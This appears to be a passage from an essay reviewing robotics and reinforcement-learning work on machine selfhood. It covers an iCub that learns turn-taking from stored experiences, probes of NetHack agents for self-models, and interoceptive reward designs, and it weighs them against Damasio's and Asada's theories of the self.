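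Another group at Hertfordshire came nearest to building the third layer. Broz, Nehaniv and colleagues (2012), in *Interaction Histories and Short Term Memory*, describe an iCub that learned to play peekaboo and take turns at drumming by comparing its present situation with stored "experiences".

Each experience covers two seconds, sampled ten times a second. It contains 107 variables: 64 pixels from the robot's left eye, 38 joint positions, whether the robot sees a face, whether it hears the person drum, and three scores for how the interaction is going. The robot also stores the action it was performing and a reward value.

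To find the past experience most like the present one, it compares each variable's readings in the two periods using an information distance:

$d(X,Y) = H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)$

Here $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $Y$ is known. The distance is zero if each set of readings determines the other. The robot adds up the distances for all the variables and picks the experience with the smallest total. Readings that stay constant involve no uncertainty, so on the face variable alone, two seconds with a face always in view are at zero distance from two seconds with no face. The robot needs its other variables to tell them apart.

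The robot then tends to choose actions that brought a high reward in the experience it has found. If the person stops playing, the robot lowers the stored reward or adds a new, less rewarding experience, and starts trying other things. It has ten ready-made actions, such as hiding its face, waving and hitting the drum, and can also pause. To play peekaboo, it hides its face and returns to a resting position. To take a turn at drumming, it raises its arm, hits the drum any number of times and lowers its arm. The robot has to learn these sequences, and when to let the person take the next turn.

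Part of the reward comes from being looked at. The person wears a gaze tracker, and the robot scores 1 whenever the person looks at its face. The rest comes from two turn-taking scores, which the robot calculates over a short-term memory of the last few seconds. For drumming, the score is

$\dfrac{0.5(R + P) - B}{N}$

where $N$ is the number of time steps in the memory, and $R$, $P$ and $B$ are the numbers in which the robot, the person and both at once were drumming. Suppose the memory holds 40 steps, and the robot drums in 15 and the person in 10. The score is 0.31 if they never overlap, but 0.06 if all the person's beats coincide with the robot's. The robot gets nothing for drumming if the person has not drummed recently, and loses 0.5 if it hides its face while the person is drumming.

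The peekaboo score is the time the person spent hiding alone plus the time the robot spent hiding, divided by the length of the memory. It counts only if the person hid alone for between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. A shorter disappearance is probably a failure of face detection, and a longer one probably means the person has left or turned away.

Broz and colleagues tested the robot with four seconds of short-term memory, one second, and none. The robot had five trials in each condition with the same trained partner, and each trial lasted at most ten minutes. They counted a game as learned after three consecutive turns by robot and person.

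| Short-term memory | Learned peekaboo | Learned drumming |
|---|---|---|
| Four seconds | 5 of 5 trials | 4 of 5 trials |
| One second | 4 of 5 trials | 3 of 5 trials |
| None | 5 of 5 trials | 0 of 5 trials |

In the successful trials, the robot took about three minutes longer on average to learn drumming with the one-second memory than with the four-second one. Peekaboo took about the same time with either. Broz and colleagues suggest that peekaboo is easier because its sequences are shorter and vary less. They report the difference between four successes at drumming and none as significant (p = 0.02), although the usual two-sided version of their test gives just under 0.05.

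It is less clear that memory made the difference. Without its short-term memory of the last few seconds, the robot could not calculate either turn-taking score, so it also lost its specific reward for drumming and had only the partner's gaze as a reward. Comparing a four-second memory with a one-second memory is fairer, and there the number of successes differs by just one trial.

This robot stores its past as separate experiences and uses them to decide what to do. But it does not take into account how recent an experience is, and it compares two-second experiences one at a time, so it cannot recall a whole game. Recalling an experience affects which action it chooses but does not change any state like arousal. None of the 107 variables describes charge, heat or wear. Broz and colleagues say that the robot has no model of the world or of itself, and they leave longer-term "narrative memory"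 to future research.

The iCub has some features of Damasio's third layer, the autobiographical self, without the first two, the protoself and the core self. In Damasio's account, a person needs a core self to have an autobiographical self, but engineers can add memory to a robot at any stage. Even a robot with all three layers might therefore have acquired them separately.

### Looking for a self inside trained agents

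Another approach is to train an agent on an ordinary task and see whether a self-model appears as a by-product. Mathis Immertreu and colleagues tried this in *Probing for consciousness in machines*, using rooms from the computer game NetHack. The agent starts on a random square of a 15-by-15 grid and has to find a staircase. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the staircase and loses 0.001 for every step. Some rooms contain three monsters, or 15 invisible traps that teleport the agent to a random square. The hardest room has both and is dark.

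After the agents had finished training, the researchers used probes to test whether the activations in each agent's network contained information about its position. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations inside a larger network. The researchers trained the probes on 200,000 recorded moments per agent and tested them on another 30,000.

In the first experiment the agent saw the whole map, so the probes might have read its position straight from the input. Later agents had a recurrent memory and saw only the 25 or 9 squares centred on themselves. The researchers also excluded positions near the walls, where the view would have revealed the location. The probes still identified the right position between 25% and 67% of the time, depending on the room and the type of probe. This is well above chance, so the agents must have been keeping track of their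 position.

Immertreu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of rudimentary models of the world and the self. It is good evidence that the agents model where they are, but a car's navigation system does that too. Damasio's protoself concerns the condition of the body. The rough equivalent in NetHack is a status line that shows the character's remaining hit points. The researchers based their agent on an existing network that could read this line, but removed the part that read it. They now recommend training agents with hit points as an input and changes in hit points as rewards.

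They also describe the activations in the agent's memory as an implicit self-model, because these activations reflect the agent's internal states over time. By that definition, every recurrent network would have a self-model. A self-model should represent the agent's condition as distinct from its surroundings, and the probes did not test for this distinction.

A probe may find information that plays no part in the agent's behaviour. Immertreu and colleagues propose altering the activations that encode position to see whether the agent moves as if it were somewhere else. The same method would work for a bodily state. If researchers changed a well-fed agent's activations to encode low energy and it went looking for food, the agent would be using its representation of its own bodily state.

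*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) concludes that the NetHack study found structural precursors, but neither a full self-model nor Damasio's layers emerging one from another. Immertreu and colleagues similarly concede that their agents do not fully capture features such as complex affect, fine-grained interoception and autobiographical memory.

### Giving an agent a body to regulate

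Candia-Rivera's framework is a plan for what the NetHack agents lack. It organises the regulation of internal states around three principles. The homeostatic principle is that an agent keeps its internal variables within a safe range. The allostatic principle is that it anticipates trouble and re-evaluates its plans in advance. The enactive principle is that it acts on its surroundings to get information it needs.

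For the homeostatic part, the agent receives a reward of

$r_t = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \, c_H(v_t)$

where $v_t$ contains internal variables such as energy and heat, $c_H$ is a cost that increases as they leave their safe ranges, and $\lambda$ sets how much that cost counts. The same variables can also change how adventurous the agent is. A designer might make an agent in poor condition more cautious, or make it explore more, as an animal may when food is scarce.

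Candia-Rivera suggests that this reward may keep task success from compensating for serious internal instability, but the subtraction does not guarantee this. With $\lambda$ set to 1, a robot that earns 10 for a delivery and receives a penalty of 5 for an overheating motor still nets a reward of 5. The designer would need a penalty that grows steeply enough near the danger point to outweigh any possible task reward.

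The framework also sets four measurable requirements for an interoceptive agent:

- It maintains explicit estimates of its own operating state.
- It keeps these variables within bounds when something disturbs them.
- It tracks its uncertainty accurately, and changes how it learns, explores or decides when that uncertainty changes.
- It adjusts its goals when its internal state deviates, instead of relying only on an external reward.

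Yoshida and Man's agents with coupled drives do well on everything except uncertainty, which they have no explicit variable for. The Nao explicitly estimates its arousal and switches from exploring to seeking a person when its arousal gets too high. Its response to novelty is also a crude response to uncertainty, but the robot doesn't regulate anything it needs to keep working.

A machine could satisfy all four requirements without having a core self, since none of them involves recording what caused a change. Candia-Rivera distinguishes interoceptive AI from machine self-awareness, which would involve explicit self-representation. The framework therefore gives engineers a useful specification for something like a protoself, but not for a core self.

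### Damasio's order and Asada's

Damasio's account of the self starts with regulation of the body, then adds objects that change the body, and then memories and plans. Asada's stages start with synchrony with objects and move through turn-taking with a caregiver to role-swapping and make-believe, with self-awareness emerging along the way.

Both orders could be right, because they are partly about different things. Damasio mainly describes what supports what in an adult, whereas Asada describes the order in which a child acquires abilities. A child might need a regulated body throughout and still discover itself through other people.

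Asada and Damasio disagree about where the self begins. Asada attributes an ecological self to an agent that synchronises with objects, and adds that the agent tunes and predicts the synchrony. This excludes two pendulum clocks that fall into step on the same beam, which nobody thinks have selves, but it would still include a drum machine that follows a drummer. Damasio would exclude the drum machine because it has no body to regulate.

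Asada could accept that answer and keep his three stages. The definition of empathy he adopts implies that the empathiser is aware of its own bodily states through interoception, but the stages do not explain where this awareness comes from, and a protoself could supply it.

His account in turn fills a gap in Damasio's, which leaves out how events that change an infant's state recur often enough for the infant to learn from them. Caregivers rock, feed and play with infants in regular patterns, and carrying infants calms them within seconds. In Damasio's terms, the caregiver's rhythm is an object that changes the body map. An infant could first register that change, then learn through turn-taking that someone else was causing it.

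Broz and colleagues' drumming game could test this combined account. Two robots would play with equally regular partners, but only one partner's drumming would lower its robot's arousal. Both robots should learn turn-taking equally fast if synchrony alone drives development, but the calmed robot should learn sooner if the effect on the body also matters. The experimenters would have to give both robots the same reward for playing, so that the calming did not act as an extra reward.

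The final stages are harder to match. A child pretending to eat presumably draws on memories of eating, so Asada's social self seems to need episodic memory, which his model does not include. Damasio's autobiographical self includes such memory but does not require the child to swap roles with anyone.

### How to test for real staging

If the layers really depend on each other, damage to a lower one should disable everything above it, and damage to a higher one should leave everything below it intact. For a robot with all three, the predictions would be as follows:

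| Component removed | Body map | Record of what changed it | Effect of remembered episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body map | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Record of what changed it | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Stored episodes | Kept | Kept | Lost |

A robot that lost its memories of past episodes would no longer become aroused at the sight of a lamp that had once burned it. It would still react to being hot and register that a lamp was heating it.

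Chella (2026), in *Sentient AI in robots and agents*, proposes experiments of this kind on a care robot that reminds people to take their medicine. Researchers would separately degrade its vision, sense of body position and sense of force, and separately remove its memories of tasks, past interactions and the user. They would have to predict the specific deficits in advance, because almost any damage makes a robot perform worse in general. Chella has not run the study, which does not target Damasio's layers, but the method would be easy to apply to them.

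Chella also asks whether a robot uses the same memory for several purposes, such as planning, correcting errors and explaining itself. A database that serves only one purpose would not count as integrated. The memory in Broz and colleagues' iCub would probably fail this test, since the robot uses it only to choose actions.

Removing components is not enough to prove staging, though, because an engineer can design one layer to depend on another. If one program reads another's output, disabling the program that produces the output will stop the one that reads it. Staging also requires the robot to learn its later layers from its earlier ones.

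To test that, experimenters could give several groups of robots the same learning network and a general-purpose memory, but not specify what to store in it. All the robots would operate in a room with a charger, a heat lamp, heavy toys and a person who sometimes cools their motors. One group would get accurate readings of their own charge, heat and joint load from the start. A second would get readings recorded from other robots, which would look realistic but be unrelated to the state of their own bodies. A third would get such recordings for the first few weeks and accurate readings after that.

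If the core layer grows out of the body map, robots in the first group should come to represent which objects change their state. The second group should not, and the third should do so later than the first. Remembered episodes should begin to affect a robot's present state only after that. The experimenters could also copy a trained body map into a new robot, which should then acquire the next layer faster than a robot given an equally well-trained vision network.

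Existing work offers small examples of one ability growing out of another. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to decode their own energy level from their own expressions and used the same decoder on their partners, but the designers had programmed this reuse. Kawai and colleagues' robot with blurred vision came closer to real staging, because its new visual categories inherited their links to movement from older ones. However, that work concerned arm-waving, not the condition of the robot's body.

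### Can partial models add up?

The builders of these robots could fairly reply that they never set out to build a complete self. A synthetic method makes progress by isolating one mechanism at a time, and a robot with every layer at once might be almost as hard to understand as an infant. Immertreu and colleagues kept their rooms simple for this reason. Broz and colleagues used a single skilled partner to learn what their design could do in principle, since if it failed with that partner, it was unlikely to succeed with a beginner. Partial models can also help correct a theory before anyone builds the whole, as when Yoshida and Man's agents observed their partners' hunger but let them starve.

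This is a good defence of the individual experiments, but it works less well for Damasio's theory. His main claim is about how the layers depend on one another, and researchers cannot test that by studying each layer in a different machine. The existing parts would not fit together either, because the Nao's arousal concerns pictures, MEI's distress concerns its battery, and the iCub's memory includes neither.

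A first test would need only two neighbouring layers in one robot. Broz and colleagues' architecture can compare experiences on any variable, so researchers could add charge, motor temperature and joint load to the existing 107. The partner would sometimes cool or recharge the robot during play, and the robot's reward would depend on its recovery instead of on a glance. The researchers could then remove the bodily variables from the stored experiences in half of the trials but keep the reward unchanged. If the robot learned just as well without those variables, its memory would not depend on a body map in the way Damasio's theory requires.
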